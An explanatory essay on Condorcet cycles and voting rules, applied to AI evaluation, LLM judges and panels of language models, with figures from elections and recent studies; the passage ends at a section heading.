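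Three programs are too few to benefit from these limits, and in small panels cycles can be more common than impartial culture predicts. Sauermann calculated the lowest possible chance of a Condorcet winner for any odd panel of independent advisers who draw their rankings from the same distribution. With three advisers and three options it is 7/9, so the chance of a cycle can reach 22%, four times the figure for impartial culture. This happens when each program submits only the hospital's three circular rankings, each with equal probability. Cycles could be even more frequent in a hospital whose programs use different criteria, because the same cycle might recur for every patient of a certain type.

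Shared information usually makes cycles less likely. Suppose each of three programs independently copies a common source half the time and otherwise ranks three treatments at random. A cycle is impossible when two or more programs copy, so its probability falls to 2.8%, from 5.6% when all three rank at random. If each program copies 80% of the time, it falls to 0.6%. These probabilities don't depend on whether the common source is accurate.

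Close votes make a cycle more likely. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) proves that, for large electorates under impartial culture, a Condorcet winner is much rarer when pairwise votes are almost tied. The effect is milder with three programs. If all three comparisons split two to one, 12 of the 102 possible profiles (11.8%) are cyclic.

The effect of a longer list depends largely on what the extra options are like. The Mallows model assumes one central ranking and makes other rankings less probable by a fixed factor for each pair they reverse. In simulations with this model, *Split Cycle* (2020) found no cycles at the top of the list with 501 or more voters. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) reports that with a fixed factor, the best option's chance of being a Condorcet winner stays roughly constant as the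 list grows. The chance falls in a normalised version, which adjusts the factor to the length of the list.

The Luce result and the standard Mallows result differ for long lists because they describe different kinds of list. Ten thousand responses from one language model may include many that are nearly as good as the best, as the Luce model with limited weights assumes. A hospital's list of ten treatments may include seven that no doctor would consider, and a cycle among those seven would do no harm. Sauermann makes a similar point about friends choosing a holiday rental, who can usually agree because some rentals are better than others.

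A reward model may be only slightly wrong even when a cycle is nearly certain. A cycle of three responses forces the model to contradict only one of the three majorities, and that majority may be only 51%. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* therefore gives less weight to cycles whose closest comparison is near 50%. Liu and colleagues count every cycle equally and leave the size of the resulting error as an open question.

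### Using the models as a benchmark

A hospital can learn how often its own programs' rankings produce a cycle only from its records, because the frequency depends on how those rankings are distributed. A probability model can help interpret the records. If three programs ranked three treatments at random, the chance of seeing no cycle in 100 independent cases would be only 0.3%, so a hospital that found none could reject the idea that its programs rank at random. This would not show that the programs were accurate, since three copies of one bad program would never produce a cycle either.

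## How often cycles appear in elections and AI evaluations

The longest records of actual rankings come from elections. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) cites Van Deemen's 2014 survey, which counted 25 cycles in 265 elections from studies dated between 1955 and 2010. That rate, 9.4%, is close to the 8.8% that random rankings of three options would produce in a large electorate. The true rate is probably lower, since elections with cycles are more likely to be studied. The studies also had no common definition of the paradox for tied preferences or even numbers of voters. Van Deemen concluded that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled.

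### Ranked ballots

Collections of ranked ballots largely avoid this selection problem because researchers can check every election in them. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in four such collections.

| Collection | Elections | Average voters | Average options | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 70,794 | 5 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 5,125 | 7 | 14 (1.3%) |
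| Australia | 328 | 48,475 | 6 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 33 | 9 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

(The averages for the online polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner. The American figures include 28 elections of officers of the American Psychological Association.)

Both American cycles were close. In a 2021 council election in Minneapolis, with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, the smallest of the three margins was 46 votes.

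The figure for online polls overstates how often cycles occur, because a poll also lacks a Condorcet winner if its leading options tie, and ties are common among a few dozen voters. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates the two cases for a varied collection that includes Tour de France results and rankings of cities. Of its profiles, 86% had a Condorcet winner, and another 8% had an option that tied with some rivals but lost to none. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to some other option, which implies a cycle. That share was about 35% for the rankings of cities.

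Many voters rank only some of the candidates, so researchers have to decide how to treat the ones left off a ballot. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) treats all unranked candidates as tied for last place. In Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022, 11,262 voters ranked only Nick Begich, so they count as preferring him to both Sarah Palin and Mary Peltola. Begich was the Condorcet winner under this rule, and dropping every ballot that named only one candidate would not have changed that.

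A candidate ranked first by a majority of voters is always a Condorcet winner, so a collection with many such elections makes cycles look rare. Graham-Squire and McCune included only the 182 elections without a majority candidate. An earlier study of 147 of these found one (0.7%) with no Condorcet winner. Cycles are therefore rare even in American elections where no candidate has a majority of first places, though this collection overlaps with Todd and Volić's, so the two are not independent evidence.

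### Surveys of voters

Most countries do not use ranked ballots, but researchers can infer voters' rankings from surveys. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which voters rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. The study converted each voter's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as ties and placing unrated parties last. Replacing each missing rating with the median rating that other voters gave the same party hardly changed the frequency of cycles.

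They found one election in which a cycle left no Condorcet winner, the Peruvian presidential election of 2011. Even that case is doubtful, because the cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also looked for cycles lower down the rankings and found five among 8,099 groups of three parties or candidates (0.06%).

Song's own data come from 1,022 German surveys in which people scored politicians from −5 to 5. Unlike Barbaro and Kurella, Song compared each pair of politicians using only the respondents who had scored both. The result was similar to theirs, with cycles in 206 of 181,579 groups of three (0.11%), some of them including a tie. Song also reports cycles in about 0.05% of groups of three films rated by Netflix users.

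These rates are around a hundredth of what random rankings would give. Barbaro and Kurella attribute this to voters mostly rating parties lower the further they were from the voter's own position on a left–right scale. If all rankings were strictly single-peaked in this way, cycles could not occur, but no large electorate meets that condition exactly. To avoid cycles, it is enough that few voters rank the middle party last. Among three parties in the 2017 Dutch election, fewer than 20% of respondents ranked the middle one, D66, last.

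The same election shows why even narrow majorities rarely form a cycle. D66 led the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also led GroenLinks, so reversing both of the other results would have created a cycle. This did not happen often when Barbaro and Kurella drew new samples from the respondents, because only the ranking GroenLinks > VVD > D66 counts against both results, and just 50 of the 938 respondents held it. A cycle would need about 16 extra respondents, all with that ranking. Respondents with other rankings would help to reverse one result at most, and many would strengthen the other.

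### Rules that miss a Condorcet winner

Voting rules fail to elect an existing Condorcet winner more often than cycles occur. In Alaska, for example, instant-runoff voting eliminated Begich before Palin and Peltola because he had the fewest first-place votes. He would have won if Palin had not run. Arrow's independence condition is meant to prevent this kind of instability, in which removing a losing candidate changes the winner.

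*An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) covers 1,171 elections, 13 of which had no Condorcet winner. In another 52, instant-runoff voting failed to elect the Condorcet winner no matter how many rankings on each ballot the researchers counted. Such failures were four times as common as elections without a Condorcet winner.

Plurality appears to do worse. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, the Condorcet winner became the largest party in only 61% of parliamentary elections under proportional representation and 68% under plurality rules. Parties in a proportional system can share power afterwards, so coming second matters less there. The Mexican presidential election of 2000 seems to show the fault that Borda described in plurality voting. Vicente Fox won the most votes, but the survey suggests that he would have lost to each of his main rivals one-on-one. Borda's rule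 chose the Condorcet winner in about 93% of the elections, so in most of them Borda and pairwise majority would have picked the same winner.

### Metrics as advisers

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studies cycles in evaluations of language models. Each metric, such as accuracy or speed, ranks the models as an adviser would rank options. The main data come from HELM, a public evaluation framework, and cover 23 models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

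On Formal Logic, one of those subjects, they found a cycle among OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5. Higher accuracy, shorter response times and shorter answers count as better.

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time, seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length, bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

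GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. If GPT-4 stands for surgery, Qwen1.5 for the drug and GPT-3.5 for waiting, this is the same profile as the hospital's.

The cycle is real, but it would probably not stop anyone from choosing a model. GPT-3.5's answers are on average about a sixth of a byte shorter than GPT-4's (a byte is roughly one character). Pairwise majority gives that difference as much weight as GPT-4's lead of 25 percentage points in accuracy. A company that cared mainly about correct answers would give accuracy more than half the weight, which would make accuracy a dictator in Arrow's sense and remove the cycle.

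Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects by searching many combinations of metrics and models, so that share doesn't measure the chance of a cycle in a typical ranking. For each subject, they searched every group of three metrics from a list of six and counted the subject if any group produced a cycle among any three models. Six metrics form 20 groups of three and 22 models form 1,540, so there could be up to 30,800 chances to find a cycle in a single subject. Even a very low rate would then produce at least one cycle in most subjects.

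Their test on 198,702 profiles is a better guide. It combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics on every subject. Pairwise majority was transitive in 93.7% of the profiles, compared with 66.6% for random rankings with the same numbers of models and metrics. Some failures are ties, because some sets have an even number of metrics. With three metrics and three models, 1.7% of the profiles were cyclic, compared with 5.6% for random rankings. The rate rose with the number of models, as the probability models predict, and reached 20% for a set of nine models. Random rankings of nine models would fail to be transitive 86% of the time.

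These 83 sets and 42 sets of metrics make 3,486 combinations, which the researchers call settings. In 1,426 of them (41%), the metrics' rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects, which guarantees a transitive majority ranking when the number of metrics is odd. Rankings can be single-peaked even when the metrics disagree. On Human Aging, for example, accuracy, time and length each favoured a different model, but all three ranked one version of GPT-4 first or second, so that version won a majority against each of the other two models. The 41% figure depends partly on how the researchers broke ties, and it fell to about 30% when they broke them at random.

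### When another model joins the list

A benchmark can avoid cycles by averaging each model's ranks across the metrics, which amounts to Borda's rule. Gordienko and colleagues tested whether adding a model to such a ranking changes the order of the others. For each of 57 subjects, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by accuracy, time and length, added one more model and ranked them again. In 44 subjects, the relative order of at least two of the original models changed.

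On High School World History, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ranked third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. The researchers then added Meta's Llama 2, which was the least accurate model and came last overall, and Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind both. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank for speed and left GPT-3.5's unchanged.

The count of 44 subjects is also generous, because it includes any subject where at least one of the 105 pairs formed by the 15 models changed. Many of these changes may involve mid-ranked models that nobody was about to choose. But developers can choose which models to compare, and a change near the top could help a developer. Pairwise majority avoids such changes but can produce a cycle.

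Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether the majority ranking is transitive and, if it is not, whether some model still beats all the others. If none does, they suggest shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. The user can then choose from the shortlist by whichever metric matters most.

### Judges that contradict themselves

Developers often use one language model to compare pairs of responses from other models. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a judge is consistent. They took instructions from AlpacaEval, an evaluation that compares models' responses, and collected three models' responses to each one. The judge compared these responses in pairs and saw every pair in both orders, because language models often favour a response for its position.

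When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, its three verdicts were inconsistent for between 4.0% of the instructions, when one model was clearly worse than the other two, and 8.5%, when all three were of similar quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, whether the models were similar or not. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

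These circles occur within a single adviser's judgments, so the adviser has no ranking to submit and no aggregation rule can repair the problem. Condorcet cycles and Arrow's theorem, by contrast, concern advisers whose own rankings are transitive. A developer can reduce the circles by using a better judge or by showing it each pair in both orders, but neither change would remove a Condorcet cycle.

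Averaging over many instructions also helps prevent cycles. Xu and colleagues found none in the average results for 20 models, but a few appeared when they gave the judge each pair only once, in a random order. The judge's inconsistency still affected the rankings, because AlpacaEval scores each model by how often it beats one fixed baseline model, and a different baseline could change the order. Comparing every pair of models and fitting the Bradley–Terry model reduced this problem. It also raised the ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the responses, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

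Both judges are now several generations old, so these rates should not be applied to current judges. The gap between the two suggests that stronger judges are more consistent, but two models are too few to establish a trend. A developer can measure a current judge's rate by having it compare all three pairs in each of a sample of triples and counting the cycles.

### Few voters, opposed criteria or close options

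Elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner, but Gordienko and colleagues found none in 16% of the HELM profiles that used accuracy, time and length. These evaluations differ from elections in several ways. They have only three metrics instead of thousands of voters, the metrics measure different things while voters have broadly similar concerns, and some of the models are nearly equal.

The number of voters does make a difference. Andrew Myers, who runs the service behind the online polls, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. (Polls with many voters may also ask different kinds of question.) However, a small panel is not enough to cause cycles, as the HELM results for three metrics show:

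| Metrics | Profiles with a transitive majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy metrics, one efficiency metric | 99.94% |
| One accuracy metric, two efficiency metrics | 80.84% |

Each row has the same number of advisers, the same models and the same subjects, so the differences must come from the metrics. This is the best evidence that opposed criteria cause cycles. The accuracy metrics differ only in details such as how much extra text they allow in a correct answer, so they almost always agree.

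The second row is less reassuring than it looks, since its ranking is transitive mainly because efficiency doesn't affect it. When the two accuracy metrics agree, they always outvote the efficiency metric.

Gordienko and colleagues' two smaller data sets, which compare conventional machine-learning methods, fit the same pattern. One used three related metrics, accuracy and two measures of robustness, and 3 of its 63 profiles (5%) had no Condorcet winner. The other ranked seven methods by accuracy, training time and prediction time, and 19 of its 80 profiles (24%) had no Condorcet winner, the same rate as for three random rankings of seven options. Hospital programs that all estimate survival should resemble the related metrics, whereas programs that rank by survival, comfort and cost could produce cycles much more often.

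Close options also matter, mostly as a precondition for cycles. In Song's data, 41,512 pairs of politicians had different median scores. The politician with the lower median won the majority vote in only 213 of these pairs, and never when the medians were more than one point apart. If the politician with the higher median wins every comparison in a group of three, the majority ranking follows the medians and there is no cycle. Any cycle among three politicians must therefore include at least one pair with equal medians or one of those 213 pairs. The Dutch election shows that close results are not sufficient, because a cycle also requires a particular combination of voter rankings.

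When options are close, measurement error can change a ranking without producing a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues took the HELM profiles in which accuracy, time and length gave a transitive ranking, and recalculated all three metrics on random resamples of the test questions. The original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the resamples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%. Someone choosing a model from these results is therefore about as likely to run into a problem because of which questions were in the test as because of a cycle.

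## Experiments with panels of language models

In the HELM data, three metrics that all measured accuracy always gave a transitive majority ranking. A panel of language models answering a factual question resembles those metrics, because every member estimates the same thing. Researchers can also grade such a panel against an answer key, which nobody has for an election, so they can test whether a different voting rule makes the panel right more often.

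### Six rules, one set of rankings

In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) asked ten copies of one model to rank the answers to each multiple-choice question, then applied several voting rules to the same ten rankings. They did this with eight models on three tests: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, which has ten answers per question, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The table gives GPT-4's scores as percentages. "One random ballot" means following a single copy picked at random. Bucklin's rule counts first places, then adds second places, and so on, until some answer has a majority.

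| Rule | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random ballot | 75.6 | 46.9 | 92.5 |
| Plurality | 82.5 | 47.3 | 92.9 |
| Bucklin | 81.9 | 47.5 | 92.7 |
| Borda | 81.9 | 47.7 | 92.8 |
| Instant runoff | 81.9 | 47.5 | 92.8 |
| Minimax | 81.9 | 47.8 | 92.8 |
| Ranked pairs | 81.9 | 47.7 | 92.9 |

On MMLU, voting raised GPT-4's score by up to 6.9 points over one random ballot, while the choice among the six rules changed it by at most 0.6. Across all eight models and three tests, the best and worst rules were within one point of each other in 20 of the 24 cases, and never more than 2.3 points apart. The models are now several generations old, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the reason the rules scored so closely still applies. If more than half of the copies of a model rank the same answer first, every voting rule in the table except Borda's must choose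 it, and this probably happens on most questions.

Comparing ranked pairs with minimax helps check whether cycles lowered the panels' scores. Both rules choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so their scores can differ only on questions without one. The scores differed by at most 0.6 points in all 24 cases, so switching from one rule to the other would have gained these panels almost nothing. This doesn't prove that cycles were rare, because the two rules often resolve a cycle in the same way.

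The rules differed more below first place. Borda's rule and ranked pairs were better than plurality at keeping wrong answers out of the top places, which matters if a doctor wants a shortlist. Plurality held up unexpectedly well when the researchers replaced some of the ten copies with voters that ranked at random. Most rules kept their accuracy until four of the ten voters were random.

Zhao and colleagues also asked the copies to score the answers. Scores can avoid Arrow's impossibility, but only if they are meaningful, and most of these models were bad at scoring. Adding up the scores from copies of Mistral 7B gave 53.1% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, compared with 71.0% for one random ballot. GPT-4's scores gave 80.7% on MMLU, which was better than a random ballot but worse than its rankings.

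In another variant, an additional copy of the model read all the ballots and made the decision itself. For GPT-4 on MMLU, this worked about as well as a vote (82.1%). When the researchers secretly replaced the real ballots with random ones, it scored 70.9%, worse than if it had ignored them. For Qwen2 72B on ARC-Challenge, random ballots cut the score from 86.0% to 36.7%. A counting rule has an advantage when the panel may include a faulty program, because it has no opinion that false ballots could change.

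### Letting the models discuss

Kaesberg's master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2024), compared three ways for agents built on Llama 3 models to settle on an answer after a discussion: a vote, a consensus, and a decision by a single judge. Consensus did best on tests of knowledge, such as MMLU and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, while votes and judges did better on tests of logic, including competition mathematics. These differences are harder to interpret than those between Zhao and colleagues' rules, because each procedure may also change the discussion and therefore the answers it combines.

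Kaesberg also found that accuracy rose when the agents wrote their own solutions before talking and fell when discussions ran long, which suggests that independence is valuable.

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often discussion leads models to agree on a wrong answer. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B) answered questions over four rounds, reading one another's reasoning between rounds. Of the questions on which they disagreed at first, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. A hospital that recorded only the final round would see three models in agreement and no reason to check, so it should also keep the first-round answers, which show the disagreement.

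### Evidence beyond the vote count

Even if the choice of voting rule makes little difference, a panel might gain from information that the ballots leave out. In *Compare to Correct*, Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each problem 32 times and recorded a confidence score for each attempt. For every pair of different answers, their method compares each attempt that gave one answer with each attempt that gave the other, and records which has the higher confidence score. An answer's final score is its number of votes multiplied by e^*a*, where *a* ranges from −1, if its attempts always lose these comparisons, to 1, if they always win.

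Suppose 20 attempts answer A and 12 answer B. If every B attempt is more confident than every A attempt, B wins by 32.6 to 7.4. If the B attempt is more confident in only 60% of the pairs of one A and one B attempt, *a* is 0.2 for B and −0.2 for A, so A wins by 16.4 to 14.7. The method improved accuracy by about 2% on average across 33 combinations of model and test.

Hua and colleagues present this as an application of Condorcet's principle. But each attempt names only one answer and does not rank the others, so there is no Condorcet winner to find, and the gain comes from the confidence scores. The comparisons can even form a cycle. Suppose the attempts behind A have confidences of 2, 4 and 9, those behind B 1, 6 and 8, and those behind C 3, 5 and 7. Then A's confidence is higher than B's in five of the nine pairs, B's is higher than C's in five, and C's is higher than A's in five. The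 method averages the comparisons, much as Borda's rule does, so it returns a three-way tie.

Another approach is to examine the agents' reasoning. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) split each agent's reasoning into steps and merge matching steps into a tree. Wherever the tree forks, another model judges which branch has better support. With small open models, this method beat a majority vote by about 3.2 points on average.

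The method is most useful when the majority is wrong and a minority is right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the auditor recovered the right answer in 65% of such cases but overturned about 3% of correct majorities. It therefore improves on majority vote if there is at least one case with a correct minority for every 24 with a correct majority. The method helps stronger models less. The gain on GSM8K was 3.3 to 4.1 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and only 0.4 to 0.7 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose majority votes were already right more than 92% of the time.

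Varying the instructions seems to help less. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes a competition entry that answered 50 olympiad-level problems by a vote among eight attempts by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The system solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. Dividing the eight attempts equally among four prompts gave 38, within the normal variation between runs, while switching to a smaller model from the same family gave 31.0. The best run solved 42 problems, but the organisers estimated that 20 attempts would include a right answer to about 45 of the 50. Some right answers therefore probably lost the vote to a more popular wrong one.

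### What correlated votes are worth

A wrong answer becomes popular only when several advisers make the same mistake. The effective number of votes measures how much a panel loses when its errors coincide. Suppose *n* advisers are equally accurate, and each scores 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Let *v* be the variance of each score and *r* the correlation between any two scores. The average of the *n* scores is the share of the panel that errs.

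1. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are *n* variances of *v* and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rv*, so the sum of the scores has variance *nv*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).
2. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average, *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.
3. The average of *m* independent advisers has variance *v*/*m*.
4. The two variances are equal when *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

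This *m* is the effective number of votes. It equals *n* when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. As the panel grows, *m* approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it, so with a correlation of 0.4, a thousand advisers are equivalent to about two and a half independent ones.

The formula matches variances, so it can misstate the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose Programs 1 and 2 are copies and Program 3 is independent of them. The average correlation over the three pairs is 1/3, so the panel is worth 3/(1 + 2/3) = 1.8 votes. Yet the copies always outvote Program 3, so the majority is exactly as accurate as either copy alone. The formula also assumes equal weights. If each copy had half a vote, the weighted average would be worth two votes.

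### Nine judges from seven companies

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models acted as judges on tests of 1,000 questions each. On MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI it picks the better of two explanations, and on RewardBench the better of two responses. Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would be if each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others, allowing for some questions being harder than others.

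| Test | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were already worth 1.96, so the other four added only 0.22.

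Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation, which averaged 0.389 for judges from different companies and about 0.44 for judges from the same one. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly reduced the effective number of votes, to 1.94.

Better aggregation methods did not help much either. The established Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among judges, without an answer key. It gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI and lost 1.3 on MNLI. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI. None of these methods closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and its independent counterpart. A method that used the measured correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse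 than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

The experiments suggest that the usual remedies are too weak, and that a hospital would gain more by finding a program with different errors than by refining its weights. They don't establish Kohli's stronger conclusion that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from such a panel, because the formula describes equally weighted votes. Other weights can in principle do better, as with the two copies above.

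The comparison with the best judge also needs care, because a hospital cannot follow that judge without first testing all nine on questions with known answers.

The answer key may create some of the correlation. On the three language tests, the "correct" answer is whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, so if all nine judges side with a large human minority, they are all marked wrong. Kohli's results partly address this concern, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on easier questions, where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. The panel was worth even less on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

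### Better models share more mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on four-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with the one-third expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Pairs from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. Replacing a panel's models with more accurate ones may therefore make their remaining mistakes more alike.

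Kohli's correlation measures how often models fail on the same questions, and Kim and colleagues measure how often they then give the same wrong answer. Both kinds of overlap make plurality voting less reliable. If twelve of fifteen models are wrong, the right answer can still win with three votes when the wrong votes split evenly among many alternatives, but it loses when they all go to one.

This also happened with more recent models in a test of Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 answered 84.3% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

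The vote was still much more accurate than the average model, which scored about 75%, so it would have been a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. If each of the 15 models had been as accurate on every question as it was overall, and their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 99% of the time, so the weak models were not the main problem.

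Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the panel contains the knowledge needed to answer them but that no unsupervised rule can recover the right answers. The figure is weak evidence for this, because fifteen programs guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The olympiad result is better evidence that right answers get lost, because its answers are numbers, which are hard to guess. A few of the shared errors on the Colombian test arose because the questions referred to a document that the researchers hadn't supplied.

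### Setting the quota by cost

The experiments so far count every error equally. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied approval decisions, in which accepting something bad and rejecting something good have different costs. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They measured a panel's loss as

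(share of good cases rejected) + κ × (share of bad cases accepted).

The factor κ is the odds that a case is bad, multiplied by how many times worse it is to accept a bad case than to reject a good one. For example, if one treatment in five is bad (odds of 1 to 4) and a wrong approval does eight times as much harm as a wrong rejection, κ is 1/4 × 8 = 2.

Li and Hai used half of the cases to choose a quota for each panel and the other half to measure its loss. They tried values of κ from 0.25 to 4 and multiplied the results by 100.

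| How they chose the quota | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest expected loss, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Lowest expected loss, using measured correlations | 50.77 |

These numbers are losses, not error rates, on a scale where rejecting everything has a loss of 100 and accepting everything has a loss of 100κ. Always choosing whichever of these two policies has the lower loss, without consulting any models, would give an average loss of 75 if the five values of κ counted equally. A majority vote lowers that by about 15 points, and a well-chosen quota lowers it by about 24.

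About four fifths of the improvement over majority voting came from taking costs and approval rates into account. Measuring the correlations as well changed the chosen quota in 41% of cases but lowered the loss by only another 1.73, so the old and new quotas must often have been almost equally good. A hospital with limited time should therefore start with the costs.

### When near-unanimity beats a majority

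Raising the quota from *k* to *k* + 1 changes the decision only in cases with exactly *k* approvals, which the panel now rejects. This is worthwhile if

κ × Pr(exactly *k* approvals, if bad) > Pr(exactly *k* approvals, if good).

Suppose nine independent programs each approve 80% of good treatments and 30% of bad ones. The table shows how many times more likely a good treatment is than a bad one to receive each number of approvals.

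| Approvals | Times more likely if good |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 78 |
| 8 | 731 |

The hospital should accept a treatment when this number is at least κ. The best quota is six if κ is 1, seven if κ is 10 and eight if κ is 100. Requiring near-unanimity is therefore right when bad treatments are common or wrong approvals do great harm.

A quota above a simple majority can also be right when accepting a bad treatment is only as harmful as rejecting a good one, if the programs approve too readily. Suppose they approve 95% of good treatments and 60% of bad ones. A majority of five of the nine programs would accept 73% of the bad treatments. A quota of eight would accept only 7% of them, and reject only 7% of the good ones. This is realistic, since some of the models in Li and Hai's study approved nearly everything on some tasks, and others rejected nearly everything.

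When programs' votes are correlated, a strict quota blocks fewer bad treatments but also rejects fewer good ones. If three programs each approve 30% of bad treatments and 80% of good ones, a unanimity rule accepts 2.7% of the bad and 51% of the good when they vote independently. If the three are copies, it accepts 30% and 80%, the same as one program. Correlation can therefore raise or lower the best quota, depending on figures like these.

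Full agreement can even be a bad sign. Suppose the nine programs in the earlier example still approve good treatments 80% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time, except that one bad treatment in ten has a feature that leads all nine to approve it. If good and bad treatments are equally common, eight approvals mean that the treatment is good by odds of about 800 to 1. Nine approvals mean odds of only about 1.3 to 1, because unanimous approval is now almost as common for bad treatments as for good ones. Li and Hai prove a similar result for large panels. In their model, if errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, the best rule may reject cases with nearly unanimous approval. No quota rule can accept a treatment with eight approvals but reject one with nine.

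### How much a larger panel can help

Li and Hai's model gives each adviser a hidden score, which adds a part common to the whole panel to a part of the adviser's own. In a very large panel the individual parts cancel out, so the majority errs whenever the common part alone is bad enough. If one adviser is right with probability *p* and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, an unlimited panel still errs with probability

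Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For pairs of open models from different families, the measured correlation averaged about 0.6. (This is the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves.) With advisers that are right 80% of the time, the formula gives an error rate of about 14% for an unlimited panel, compared with 20% for one adviser. Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes independence, would have the error vanish.

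Repeated answers from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote among three of them reduced the average loss by only 0.001 before scaling. Zhao and colleagues found a gain of 6.9 points for ten copies of GPT-4 but gains below one point for several other models, so the benefit of voting probably depends on how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Li and Hai's models gave a single verdict, with moderate randomness. Models that work through a long calculation can make independent errors at more steps, which may be why repeated attempts help more in mathematics.

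A hospital can test this cheaply before paying for a larger panel by computing the correlation between its programs' errors on past cases with known outcomes. In Kohli's data, the estimate stabilized after about 200 questions.

### Sending a case to a person

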